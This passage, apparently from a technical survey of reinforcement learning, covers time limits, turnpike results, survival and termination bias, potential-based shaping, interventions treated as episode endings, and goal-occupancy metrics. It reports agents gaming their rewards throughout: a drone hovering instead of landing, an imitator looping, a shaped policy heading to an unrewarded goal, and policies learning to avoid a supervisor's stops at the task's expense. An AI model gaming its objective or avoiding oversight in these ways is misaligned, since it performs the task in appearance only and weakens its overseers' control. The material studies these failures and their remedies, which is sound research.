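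A problem has the turnpike property if, for any distance ε > 0, the number of steps an optimal plan spends further than ε from the steady state has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the horizon T. In a stronger version, the distance at step t is at most C(ρᵗ + ρᵀ⁻ᵗ), where C is a constant and ρ is less than 1. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the plan is more than 0.05 away from the steady state for fewer than 30 steps at each end, whether the run lasts 300 steps or 3,000.

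Faulwasser and Grüne give two main conditions for this. The system must be able to reach the steady state from its starting points with limited loss. It must also lose something for every step it spends away from the steady state, apart from gains that stay bounded however long the run is. The formal version of the second condition is *strict dissipativity*.

The proof compares the cost of the best plan with that of a simpler plan, which goes to the steady state and stays there. Let ℓ be the cost per step at the steady state, and suppose the best plan spends K of its T steps more than ε away from that state. Strict dissipativity implies that the best plan costs at least Tℓ + Kα − c₁, where α is the minimum extra cost of a step at that distance and c₁ is a constant. The simpler plan costs at most Tℓ + c₂, where c₂ is another constant. The best plan can't cost more than the simpler one, so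 K is at most (c₁ + c₂)/α, however large T is.

The plan doesn't always leave the steady state at the end. It leaves if the task prescribes a different final state, if finishing elsewhere is rewarded, or if it can gain reward by using up something that is valuable only while the run continues, such as the Hopper's balance.

*Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) gives a version for tasks with finitely many states and actions, the kind used in reinforcement learning. If γ is below 1, there is a number K* such that every action an optimal policy takes in a finite run, except the last K*, is also optimal in an endless run. This is because the value of a state with k steps left approaches its value in an endless run as k grows. Once the difference is smaller than half the smallest loss from an action that is suboptimal in an endless run, no such action can be optimal in the finite run.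 In the Last Moment problem, K* is 1 when γ is above one half.

This guarantee can be weak. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and the least harmful mistake lowers the return by 1, the argument guarantees good long-run actions only when more than about 530 steps are left. It therefore guarantees nothing for a 300-step episode, although the true K* may be far smaller.

Without discounting, Piunovskiy's theorem requires the gain from one extra step to become the same in every state as the horizon grows, and its conclusion can fail when this condition isn't met. Traps violate the condition. The Last Moment problem does too, since the gain from an extra step is −1 in state B and 0 in state A, but the best plan still stays in A until the end. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

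A time-aware policy should show good long-run behavior for most of an episode if the episode is much longer than the time the policy needs to settle in and to exploit the ending. The Two-Goal Gridworld, with its three-step limit, has no middle period in which this could happen. For the Hopper, the theory is only a guide, for two reasons. The Hopper's steady behavior is a repeating gait rather than a single state, although turnpikes can be more general sets, and nobody knows exactly how close the trained policy is to the optimum. Strict dissipativity helps with the second problem, since Faulwasser and Grüne report that in many systems it also keeps nearly optimal plans close to the turnpike.

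### After the clock reaches zero

If a run continues past the time limit, a policy that sees the time remaining receives values that never occurred in training. A common implementation, SB3-Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.wrappers.time_feature*, adds the fraction of time remaining to the input. This fraction starts at 1, reaches 0 at the limit and then turns negative, so a policy with a 300-step limit receives −1 at step 600. A similar tool in Gymnasium's *Observation Wrappers* declares a time range of 0 to 500 for a pole-balancing task, and a longer run exceeds that range. A neural network still produces an action for such inputs, but it wasn't trained to choose sensible actions for them.

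One solution is to fix the clock at a value that leaves plenty of time. In the Last Moment problem, an agent whose clock always shows ten steps left stays in A forever, which is the best it can do in an endless run. If the clock always shows one step left, the agent jumps immediately and then loses 1 at every step.

Engineers use the same idea in *receding-horizon control*, where they plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out only the beginning of the plan and then plan again. Faulwasser and Grüne report that this is approximately optimal over an endless run under essentially the turnpike conditions. This is harder with a learned policy, because a full clock occurred only in starting states during training, never with a Hopper at full speed and all 300 steps left. A clock value from the middle of the episode is probably safer, because it occurred in training together with normal hopping.

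SB3-Contrib includes a test mode that holds the time-remaining input constant, to check whether the agent has merely memorized a sequence of actions. The documentation says the constant is 0, but the code sets it to 1. For a policy like the Hopper's, 0 would mean that it is time to leap and 1 that the episode has just begun, so anyone who uses this mode should check the value.

Restarting the clock works only if an operator does it before the policy begins its final behavior. By the time the clock reaches zero, the Last Moment agent is already in the trap and the Hopper is already falling. Each restart, even an early one, would also cause a sudden change in the policy's input.

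The most direct solution is to retrain the policy without a clock and bootstrap at time-outs. This method produced the Hopper that kept going for a million steps after training on 200-step episodes. In the workshop version, which used 40 random seeds, policies trained this way reached a million steps seven times, while the longest run of standard PPO lasted 7,238 steps. Retraining can therefore work very well, but not reliably.

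The closest tests of altered clocks come from robot policies trained by imitation. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) studied a policy that remembers 32 past camera images, each stamped with its time step. In one simulated task, the robot has to move a cube a given number of times and then press a button. When they multiplied all time stamps by 1.5, success fell from 47 to 18 of 50 episodes, and in every failure the robot pressed the button too early. When they halved the stamps, the robot repeated the movement too many times. The demonstrations had run at such a steady pace that the time step alone predicted the number of completed repetitions in 89 percent of cases, and the policy had learned to rely on the time stamps.

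Zhang and An also made the robot pause, which lowered its success even when they froze the time stamps during the pause. In uninterrupted runs, a policy trained without time stamps counted as well as one trained with them. But two five-second pauses cut the success of the policy without stamps to 21 of 50 episodes on this task and 14 of 50 on a similar one. Images of the pause took up part of its memory, so it still treated waiting as progress. A policy that acts only on its current input has no such memory, but removing the explicit clock may not be enough for one that remembers past observations.

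### Choosing between a clock and no clock

If the deadline is real and the best action changes as it approaches, the policy should receive the time remaining. Elapsed time is enough only when the limit never varies. If the limit varies, as when a language model gets a different token budget for each request, the policy needs to see the time remaining and be trained with many different limits. *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Reinke, 2020) presents two algorithms that adapt to a new limit without retraining.

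Some tasks with real endings don't need a clock. If the deadline is much further away than K*, the clock affects only a small part of the run, and leaving it out does little harm unless the last steps matter a great deal. If the ending is equally likely at every step, the time already spent gives no information about the time left. Piunovskiy notes that discounting can be interpreted as a random ending of this kind, so an ordinary discounted policy already accounts for it.

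If the time limit exists only for training, the policy should not see the time remaining, and the learner should bootstrap at time-outs. The designer should also check whether memory or some other input reveals the time. If a time-aware policy has to run past its deadline and can't be retrained, the best option is to test several mid-episode values for its time input and fix the input at one of them.

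## Setting what an ending is worth to the policy

When training treats an ending as terminal, all reward after it counts as zero. This makes ending the episode better for the policy than continuing if the remaining rewards would have been negative overall, and worse if they would have been positive. The designer therefore sets the value of every ending, often unintentionally, when choosing the sign and size of the ordinary step rewards.

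### Hovering beside the goal

Suppose a drone earns a reward of 0.1 for every step it spends close to a landing pad and 1 for landing, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying close forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, while landing is worth 1. Waiting one step and then landing is worth 0.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09, so the drone always does better by delaying the landing. For a step reward r and a goal reward R, waiting gives a higher return whenever r > (1 − γ)R. To make the drone land, the designer would have to raise the landing reward above 10 or lower the reward for staying close below 0.01 per step.

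Negative step rewards have the opposite effect. In the corridor with the charging dock, suppose every step gives a reward of −0.5 and reaching the dock adds 1. From cell 1, taking the four steps to the dock returns about −1, while taking the single step into the stairwell returns −0.5, so the robot should choose the stairwell. From cell 2, the dock is the better choice, at about −0.5 against −1, so the problem appears only in episodes that pass through cell 1.

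Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the first effect *survival bias* and the second *termination bias*. Neither is a fault if it matches the task. A reward of 1 per step is sensible for training a robot to balance a pole, as is a penalty per step for training one to finish a task quickly.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every step's reward raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. If an episode ends after N steps, the constant adds c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), which can change the best policy because N depends on the policy. Milosevic and colleagues use this effect deliberately in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated humanoid with 90 muscles receives a reward of 1 minus its effort at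 each step, and exceeding a limit, such as the one on joint torque, reduces the probability that rewards continue. The constant 1 therefore rewards the humanoid for staying within its limits, and the researchers could train it without tuning a separate penalty.

### Why an imitator loops

Survival bias is harder to notice when nobody writes the reward by hand. In *adversarial imitation learning*, a second network called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's steps from the policy's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, and the policy's reward increases with D. A common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative.

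*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the consequence in a task with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The imitator goes back from state 2 to state 1 once, then moves through state 2 again to the goal.

The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the imitator's, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The step into the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the imitator's, which gives D = 2/3. The expert never steps back, so that step has D = 0. With base-10 logarithms, the rewards are about 0.3, 0.477 and 0. (Natural logarithms would multiply all three by 2.3 and change nothing else.) With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

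- finishing directly: 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77
- looping once: 0.3 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.477 ≈ 1.06

The detour delays the final reward by two steps, which lowers its value by about 0.01, but it lets the agent collect the first reward of 0.3 again. Finishing directly would be better only if the first reward were below about 0.01. With these rewards fixed, looping forever would be worth about 15.

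In real training the discriminator changes along with the policy, so this calculation doesn't prove that the imitator ends up in a loop. But copying the expert perfectly would not be stable either. Both of the expert's steps would have D = 1/2 and a reward of 0.3, for a return of 0.60, while looping once would return 0.89 if the step back still had a reward of zero.

Jena and colleagues generalize the argument to an expert path of any length. Their ideal discriminator gives a reward of R for an expert action and 0 for any other. Just before the goal, the policy can finish and receive a final reward of R, or it can alternate forever between a wrong action and an expert action, for a discounted return of γR/(1 − γ²). Looping gives the higher return whenever γ is above about 0.618, and discount factors used in practice are nearly always higher.

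Survival bias can also make an imitation method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper policy with a discriminator whose output they fixed at 0.5 at every step, so the reward was a positive constant and contained no information about the expert. The policy still reached about a third of the expert's score and outscored a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Any positive constant reward favors staying upright, which is most of what Hopper requires.

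### A learned reward for the absorbing state

The repair that Kostrikov and colleagues propose is to stop assuming that zero reward follows an ending. Whenever an episode reaches a terminal state, they add a step into an absorbing state and a step from the absorbing state to itself. They do this for the expert's demonstrations as well as the policy's own episodes. An extra input marks the absorbing state, and all its other inputs are zero. The discriminator judges these added steps like any others, so the absorbing state gets a learned reward rₐ, and the last real step is worth

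r + γrₐ/(1 − γ)

If the expert finishes and the policy doesn't, the absorbing state is typical of the expert and gets a high reward. If rₐ is 0.3 in the three-state task, finishing directly returns about 30.2 and looping once returns about 29.9, so the detour no longer gives a higher return. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried using the formula directly in the training target, but this was much less stable than letting the value build up through bootstrapping.

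They tested the repair on a simulated robot arm with three blocks on a table. One task was to reach a given block as quickly as possible, and the other was to push one block up against another. People recorded the demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller. The policy failed completely with the reward −log(1 − D) and ordinary endings, despite 600 demonstrations, but quickly learned to imitate them with the learned absorbing-state reward.

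The absorbing state has the same inputs however the episode ended. Jena and colleagues object that the discriminator therefore can't distinguish a finished task from a failed one, and that if most of the return comes from the absorbing state, the policy can earn most of it through any ending. They also point out that the method requires changes to the environment, which aren't always possible. Giving goals and failures separate absorbing states would be a natural way to answer the first objection.

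### Neutral rewards

Jena and colleagues propose changing the reward function instead, to log D − log(1 − D). This *neutral reward* is positive for steps that look like the expert's and negative for steps that don't, so the wrong actions in a loop reduce its total reward. In the three-state task, the step from 1 to 2 earns 0, the step into the goal earns about 0.3 and the step back earns a large negative reward. The neutral reward also discourages stopping early by a wrong action, because that action gets a negative reward where the expert's would have earned a positive one.

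The experiments compared the methods in five small gridworlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends only at the goal. The other three also have endings that count as failures: opening a door of the wrong color in GoToDoor, opening the blue door before the red one in RedBlueDoors, and touching lava in DistShift. The table shows the percentage of successes in 60 test runs per task.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
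|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Neutral, log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

GoToDoor has four doors and only the red one counts, so a policy that opened doors at random would succeed a quarter of the time. The 26 percent for the learned absorbing-state reward is what we would expect if the reward trained the policy to end the episode but not to choose the right door. However, Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method, which learns only from fresh data, while the original learns from a replay buffer. The neutral reward's advantage over the negative one is also small, about two runs out of 60 in GoToDoor.

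The neutral reward did much worse on simulated robots. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward functions on six control tasks, with scores scaled so that the expert gets 1. The neutral reward scored about 0 on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d and 0.32 on BipedalWalker, but 1.1 on HalfCheetah and 0.91 on Reacher. The positive reward scored above 0.9 on all six.

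The neutral reward failed or struggled on the four tasks where a fall or a bad pose ends the episode, but not on HalfCheetah and Reacher, which stop only at the time limit. Kostrikov and colleagues had described a likely cause. The neutral reward can take either sign, but it is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the untrained policy from the expert. The policy therefore learns to end the episode before it has learned anything from the expert.

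Making every reward positive is not enough either. One of Wang's reward functions always gives between 1 and 2.7 per step, and it failed on Ant and did poorly on Walker2d. Wang suspects that giving a reward of at least 1 for steps that look nothing like the expert's harms early learning. Functions that range from 0 to 1 worked on all six tasks.

On this evidence, the neutral reward suits tasks that can end in several ways, provided the policy survives long enough to learn. The learned absorbing-state reward suits tasks where all endings mean the same thing. The positive reward works well for walking robots that only have to stay up, because its bias toward longer episodes matches the task.

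### Reward shaping and the last potential

Designers often add small rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*, and these rewards can produce loops too. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe a 1998 bicycle simulation in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 meters in radius, around its starting point.

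Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to shaping rewards that don't come from a *potential*, a function Φ that gives each state a number. Their *potential-based* shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back returns it. Over an episode of N steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

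shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The policy can't influence the first state. In an endless run, the term for the last state shrinks to zero, so the best policy doesn't change. In an episode that ends, that term remains, and the policy can influence it by choosing where to end.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighboring state with a potential of 0 and with γ = 0.99, entering the first goal gives a total reward of 990 and entering the second gives 109.9, so shaping leads the policy to the goal with no reward of its own. Setting the potential to zero at both goals restores the original rewards of 0 and 100. Grześ had earlier suggested omitting the shaping reward on the final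 step, but this only moves the problem back to the states before the goals. Ng and colleagues had left shaping rewards undefined at goal states because no action happens there, but Grześ points out that a goal's potential still affects the reward for the step that reaches it.

The hovering drone results from the same error. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a constant step reward is equivalent to a constant potential. The drone's 0.1 per step corresponds to a potential of −10 in every state, because 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1. With zero potential after landing, the last step earns a shaping reward of 0 + 10 = 10, which the original design left out. Adding the 1 for landing gives 11, compared with 10 for hovering, so the drone would land.

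Setting the potential to zero at every terminal state leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can mislead a policy that is still learning. In *Reward Machines* (2020), a robot has to deliver coffee in an office without breaking decorations. With γ = 0.9, the shaping gives the robot a reward of 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration, because that also ends the episode. The robot would eventually collect the same amount by doing nothing, but early in training the immediate reward stands out. Müller and Kudenko warn that large shaping rewards at endings can drive exploration towards every ending or away from all of them.

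*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the only reward is at the goal and the final potential is always zero, all episodes from the same start that miss the goal have the same shaped return, however close they came. Its method therefore keeps the final potential and gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when the potential is learned, learning won't ensure that the final potential is zero, so a programmer who wants the guarantee has to set it to zero explicitly.

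### Potentials at a time-out

Grześ requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode stops, including at a step limit, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in other episodes. Müller and Kudenko repeat this rule, which is correct for learners that add up the rewards of an episode and count nothing afterwards. For these learners, the leftover term that *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) identifies as the source of bias is 61 percent of the last state's potential after 50 steps with γ = 0.99, and almost nothing after 1,000.

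The rule is wrong for a learner that bootstraps at time-outs. As Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, restate the theorem of Ng and colleagues, shaping lowers the best value of each state by exactly its potential. If V is the original value, the target at a time-out is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) = r + γV(s′) − Φ(s)

When the learner bootstraps from the last state, that state's potential cancels out of the target, as it does at any ordinary step. If the programmer sets the potential to zero in the shaping reward but still bootstraps from the shaped value, the target is too low by γΦ(s′). With a potential of 10 and a discount of 0.99, the error is 9.9. The programmer should therefore set the potential to zero only where the target is the reward alone.

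### Interventions as endings

A person who supervises a robot may stop it when it does something unacceptable, and training then has to give that ending a value too. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa fine-tune an existing policy with a reward of −1 for each emergency stop and 0 otherwise. The supervisor in their experiments was a program that followed fixed rules, so the results don't directly show how people intervene.

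As a check, Pronovost and colleagues set the intervention reward to zero as well, which should have left the original policy unchanged. When they marked each stop as a termination, the policy learned to avoid interventions anyway, and its success rate at landing a simulated spacecraft collapsed. The fine-tuning objective still contained terms for the randomness of the policy's actions and for its closeness to the original policy, and these terms stopped when the episode ended. They conclude that losing everything after the stop outweighed the rest of the objective.

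They therefore treat an intervention as a time-out, so the learner bootstraps from the next state and the only penalty for the stop is the 1 that the designer chose. If the intervention counted as terminal, the policy would also lose all its expected future reward.

Even with this correction, avoiding interventions is a poor substitute for the task. In one test, the supervisor stopped the spacecraft only when it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid these interventions learned to stay away from the ground. The spacecraft landed when the policy was also trained to stay close to the original policy.

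Milosevic and colleagues offer another option for violations that should lose the policy future reward. In their *virtual termination*, a violation reduces the credit for later rewards but the simulation continues, so the learner still gets data on what happens afterwards.

### How to recognize the incentive

Average episode length is informative only alongside the success rate. With the positive reward, episodes in all five of Jena and colleagues' gridworlds ran to the time limit and the policy failed the task. With the negative reward in GoToDoor, episodes were shorter than with the neutral reward, but fewer succeeded. A designer should therefore count goals, failures and time-outs separately throughout training. If the return is rising, survival bias is likely when time-outs replace goals, and termination bias is likely when failures come earlier and more often.

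Value estimates can reveal survival bias before the behavior is obvious. One step from the goal, the estimate should be close to the reward for finishing. For the drone, it would be near 10 although the reward for landing is 1, which means the estimated return is higher for waiting than for landing.

It also helps to train a policy on a constant reward, as Kostrikov and colleagues did with the Hopper, because anything the policy learns then comes only from the episode endings. In Jena and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained on a constant negative reward solved the Empty task in every test run, so success on that task is not evidence of imitation. In the GoToDoor task, a policy trained on the same reward reached the red door in 38 percent of runs.

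Handling time-outs incorrectly can hide survival bias. If the drone trains in ten-step episodes and the learner treats time-outs as terminal states, constant hovering appears to be worth at most about 0.96, the discounted sum of ten step rewards, which is less than the 1 for landing. Correcting the time-out code raises the estimate to 10, and the drone may then stop landing. The correction is still right, but the reward for hovering needs to change.

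## Checking whether a policy stays at its goal

Even if training gives every ending the right value, a policy can reach its goal and then leave it. For example, a robot arm that must hold a part in place for welding fails if it reaches the right position but then lets the part drift away. This failure can't appear in training episodes that end on arrival, as in the corridor with the charging dock.

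### Action values at the goal

The episode resets before the agent can act at the goal, so Q-learning never updates the action values there and they keep their initial values. The target for the step into the goal doesn't use these values, so even absurd ones would cause no visible error in training.

Theoretical work can assume that an agent stays at its goal once it gets there. *GCHR* (2025), a paper on training one policy to reach many goals, simplifies its mathematics by treating every goal state as absorbing, which means the agent remains there whatever action it takes.

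### Three policies for a seven-cell corridor

A corridor has seven cells, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right, with a wall at each end. The goal is cell 4. The robot can step left, step right or stay where it is, and stepping into a wall leaves it in place. Every training episode starts in cell 1, 2 or 3 and ends when the robot enters cell 4. A policy with one fixed action per cell succeeds every time if it steps right in cells 1 to 3, whatever it does in the other four cells. Here are three such policies:

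| Policy | Cells 1–3 | Cell 4 | Cells 5–7 | Behavior without the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | right | stay | left | stays in cell 4 |
| Alternating | right | right | left | alternates between cells 4 and 5 |
| Running on | right | right | right | ends up against the wall in cell 7 |

With three possible actions in each of four untrained cells, 3⁴ = 81 policies have a perfect training record. Once the ending is removed, 27 of them stay in cell 4. Another 36 alternate between cell 4 and one of its neighbors, so they spend half their time at the goal. The remaining 18 pass through the goal once and never return. A learner doesn't pick one of the 81 at random, so these counts are not probabilities.

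### How start states and generalization select a policy

If episodes also start in cells 5 to 7, a successful policy has to step left in those cells, so the robot can't keep moving right after it reaches the goal. Only the action in cell 4 is still not determined by training, so the robot may stay there or move back and forth between cell 4 and either cell 3 or cell 5. Varied start states therefore keep the robot close to the goal but don't make it stay there.

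When a learner stores its values in a table, the choice among these depends on details of the program. Suppose all values start at zero and the program breaks ties by taking the first action on its list. If that action is "left", the robot alternates between cells 3 and 4. Reordering the list could change the robot's long-run behavior without changing any training score.

A neural network's action in cell 4 depends on what it learned in other cells. If all episodes start on the left, every successful action in the data is a step right. The simplest extrapolation is to step right everywhere, which takes the robot to cell 7. If episodes start on both sides, the output has to change from right to left somewhere between cells 3 and 5. When the output is a speed, a smooth change from +1 to −1 passes through zero near cell 4, and the robot comes to rest close to the goal. When the network has to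 choose among three separate actions, it will probably choose a step, because staying was a poor choice in every cell where the robot tried it. The robot will then move back and forth around the goal.

A policy can also wander irregularly because it acts at random in cell 4. If it picks each action there with equal probability and always steps back to cell 4 from the neighboring cells, it spends 60 percent of its time at the goal. Such movement around the goal is a failure if the task requires the robot to hold still, whether or not the movement counts as an attractor.

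### Success rate and goal occupancy

Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, measure arriving and staying separately, over runs of a fixed number of steps H:

- The *success rate* is the share of runs in which the agent is in the goal region at least once.
- *Goal occupancy* is the average number of steps the agent spends in the goal region.

In a 100-step run from cell 1, all three policies reach the goal at step 3 and have a success rate of 100 percent. Goal occupancy is 98 steps for the policy that stays, 49 for the one that alternates and 1 for the one that runs on.

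Goal occupancy alone doesn't show what went wrong. If a policy averages 500 of 1,000 steps in the goal region, every run may have arrived halfway through and stayed, half the runs may never have arrived, or every run may have arrived early and then kept leaving. An evaluator should therefore also report the share of steps spent in the region after the first arrival, and how often the agent left. These measurements also depend on the size of the region. If it covered both cell 4 and cell 5, the alternating policy would appear never to leave.

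Many evaluations record only whether the policy reaches its goal, which *SOLE-R1* describes as consistent with earlier work on robot manipulation. Others end the run too soon to measure anything else. In *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which general-purpose AI models control robots, one task is to place a white mug. Claude Opus 5.5 commanded the gripper to release for 15 steps, but the simulator registered success after one step and ended the run, so we can't tell what the model would have done next.

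### Arriving as fast as possible

Some learning methods try to minimize the time until the agent arrives. Survival Reinforcement Learning starts from an objective of this kind, in which the value of an action is

Q = −Σ γᵗ × (probability that the agent has not arrived by step t)

Each step before arrival gives a reward of −1, discounted by how late it comes, and each step after arrival gives 0. Suppose a humanoid robot can either lunge at its goal, arriving after 100 steps and falling five steps later, or walk carefully, arriving after 150 steps and staying until step 1,000. With γ = 0.999, the lunge has a value of about −95 and the careful walk about −139, so the lunge scores higher. If the objective is instead the discounted number of steps spent at the goal, the lunge scores about 4.5 and the careful walk about 493.

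Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues found this lunge in simulation. With arrival time as the objective, the success rate of their Humanoid policy rose from below 40 percent with a 4-layer network to 100 percent with 32 layers. But at every network size the humanoid spent almost no time at the goal, because it threw itself at the target at full speed and fell. In a task where a robot arm pushes a cube to a target, larger networks raised the success rate from about 40 to 90 percent, but the cube spent almost no time at the target because the arm hit it so hard that it slid past.

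With the same objective, a four-legged robot called Ant overshot slightly, turned back and spent more than 800 of 1,000 steps at the goal. Minimizing arrival time favors returning whenever the Ant is outside the goal region, but this can't help the Humanoid after a fall.

In these tasks, episodes continued after the agents reached the goal, so the agents acted there during training. But the value formula still treated arrival as the end and ignored everything after it. Letting episodes continue past arrival therefore isn't enough to teach a policy to stay there if the learning objective still ends at arrival.

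### When the agent arrives too fast to stay

Even if a policy acts correctly once it reaches the goal, it may be too late to stay there. Suppose a cart has to stop inside a zone 1 meter long, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 meters per second every second. If it enters at 2 meters per second, it needs the full 1 meter to stop. At 3 meters per second it needs 2.25 meters, so it will leave the zone even if it brakes fully the whole way.

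*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (Chenevert, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the *robust viability kernel*, the set of states that the policy has to reach in such cases. It is the part of the target set from which some policy can keep the system inside the target set forever, despite disturbances up to a given size. For the cart, the kernel contains combinations of position and speed that leave enough room to brake. A policy trained only to reach the target set may enter it outside the kernel, and the system will then leave again.

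Chenevert and colleagues' method first learns the kernel and a policy for staying in it. It then learns a second policy that steers the system to the kernel, rather than to the target set as a whole, and switches to the staying policy on arrival. They prove that this works from every state where the task is possible, provided that training introduces no errors. In their simulations with learned networks, the method identified those states with more than 95 percent accuracy. However, a mistake near the kernel's boundary may make the system switch policies in a state from which it can't stay in the target set.

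### Requiring 32 consecutive steps at the goal

Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues use a simpler remedy, counting the agent as having arrived only if it matches the goal for k steps in a row. Their method learns from *hindsight relabeling*, which treats a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal. They replace this single state with k consecutive states from the same run. When they update the policy, they repeat the same goal k times, so the agent gets no credit for only passing through it.

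With k = 32 and 32 layers, the Humanoid slowed down as it approached the target and spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps there. With k = 20, the arm kept the cube at its target for about 800 steps.

The researchers also measured an *exit probability* over 200 runs per setting, with 16-layer networks. For each step t, they took the runs that had already begun a stay of at least k steps and found the share that were outside the goal region at step t. The exit probability is the largest of these shares. With k = 1, it was about 1 in both tasks. For the arm, it fell to 0.30 with k = 4 and to almost 0 with k = 32. For the Humanoid, it stayed near 1 up to k = 8, then fell to 0.75 with k = 16 and 0.43 with k = 32. The Humanoid probably needed a larger k because it has to keep balancing, while a cube at its target lies still by itself.

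The exit probability p gives a lower bound on goal occupancy:

goal occupancy ≥ (1 − p) × (H − T̄)

Here T̄ is the average number of steps before the agent begins a stay of at least k steps, counting runs that never do so as H. If H is 1,000, T̄ is 150 and p is 0.43, the bound is 0.57 × 850, or about 485 steps. That is close to the Humanoid's measured occupancy of about half the run at this network size. The exit probability is not the chance of leaving at each step, since a chance of 0.43 at every step would mean the Humanoid stayed for little more than two steps on average.

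A low bound doesn't mean that occupancy is low. In the 100-step corridor run from cell 1, the staying policy has p = 0 and the bound is 98, which is exact. The alternating policy is always outside the goal at even steps, so p = 1 and the bound is 0, although the robot spends 49 steps in the goal. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that uses a separate exit probability for each step, which gives the correct 49.

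### Falls after the required stay

Nothing after the required stay affects the objective, just as nothing after arrival affected the original. A humanoid that stands for 32 steps, about 3 percent of a run, and then falls still gets full credit.

In *ChronoSRL*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) found that such falls are common. Using Survival Reinforcement Learning with eight-layer networks, the Humanoid reached its goal in 94 percent of runs but lost more than 40 percent of the steps to falls. The comparison puts the method at a disadvantage, because it only begins to succeed on this task at eight layers.

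Bohlinger and Peters's method keeps the 32-step requirement and also predicts whether the agent will be at the goal at each later time, up to 1,000 steps ahead. After a fall, the correct prediction is zero for the rest of that period, so actions that lead to a fall lose value even if the fall comes long after arrival. Bohlinger and Peters trained 16-layer Humanoid policies with and without this prediction. With it, the Humanoid spent 830 of 1,000 steps at the goal and lost 106 to falls. Without it, the Humanoid still reached the goal in 98 percent of runs but spent only 509 steps there and lost 426 to falls.

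An objective based on time at the goal can also fail if the data omit the time lost after a fall. *Contrastive reinforcement learning* (CRL) trains a network to recognize which states follow from which actions, and selects actions after which the goal is a likely future state. Bohlinger and Peters tested two contrastive methods on a simulated four-legged robot that had to maintain a given velocity. Both learned to fall in the required direction, although in principle CRL favors staying at the goal. Their episodes lasted 32 to 41 steps, while a robot that added nothing to its built-in gait stayed up for 54. A likely reason is that these methods take future states only from the same episode, so the steps lost after a fall are missing from the data instead of counting as time away from the goal.

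### A higher success rate with shorter stays

Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compared three training methods on nine simulated tasks. In CRL, the baseline, the policy receives the goal's coordinates. In Direct-DCP, the policy receives the direction and distance to the goal, measured in a representation that the learner builds from its own experience. DCP uses the same kind of input, but during training it sends the agent to intermediate targets, which are states the agent has visited before, and sets a new target every 25 steps.

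DCP had a higher success rate than the baseline on seven of the nine tasks. For eight of the tasks, the table shows the average percentage of steps after arrival that the agent spent in the goal region. The ninth is left out because too few runs reached the goal.

| Task | CRL | Direct-DCP | DCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze Big | 80 | 66 | 57 |
| AntMaze Hardest | 70 | 56 | 57 |
| Ant U-Maze | 87 | 86 | 66 |
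| AntPush | 77 | 81 | 65 |
| AntSoccer | 49 | 47 | 43 |
| PusherEasy | 79 | 44 | 63 |
| PusherHard | 69 | 39 | 66 |
| PusherHard Far | 60 | 36 | 61 |

The baseline stayed longer than DCP on seven of these eight tasks, even though it reached the goal less often on six of them. Part of the difference may arise because stays are measured only in episodes that reach the goal, so a policy that succeeds only when the goal is easy to reach is measured only in those easier episodes. On the three Pusher tasks, where a robot arm pushes a cylinder, some of the baseline's percentages are also based on very few successes. In PusherEasy, they ranged from 32 to 100 between training runs. The evidence is stronger in AntMaze Big, where the baseline's lowest percentage in any training run (78) was higher than DCP's highest (67).

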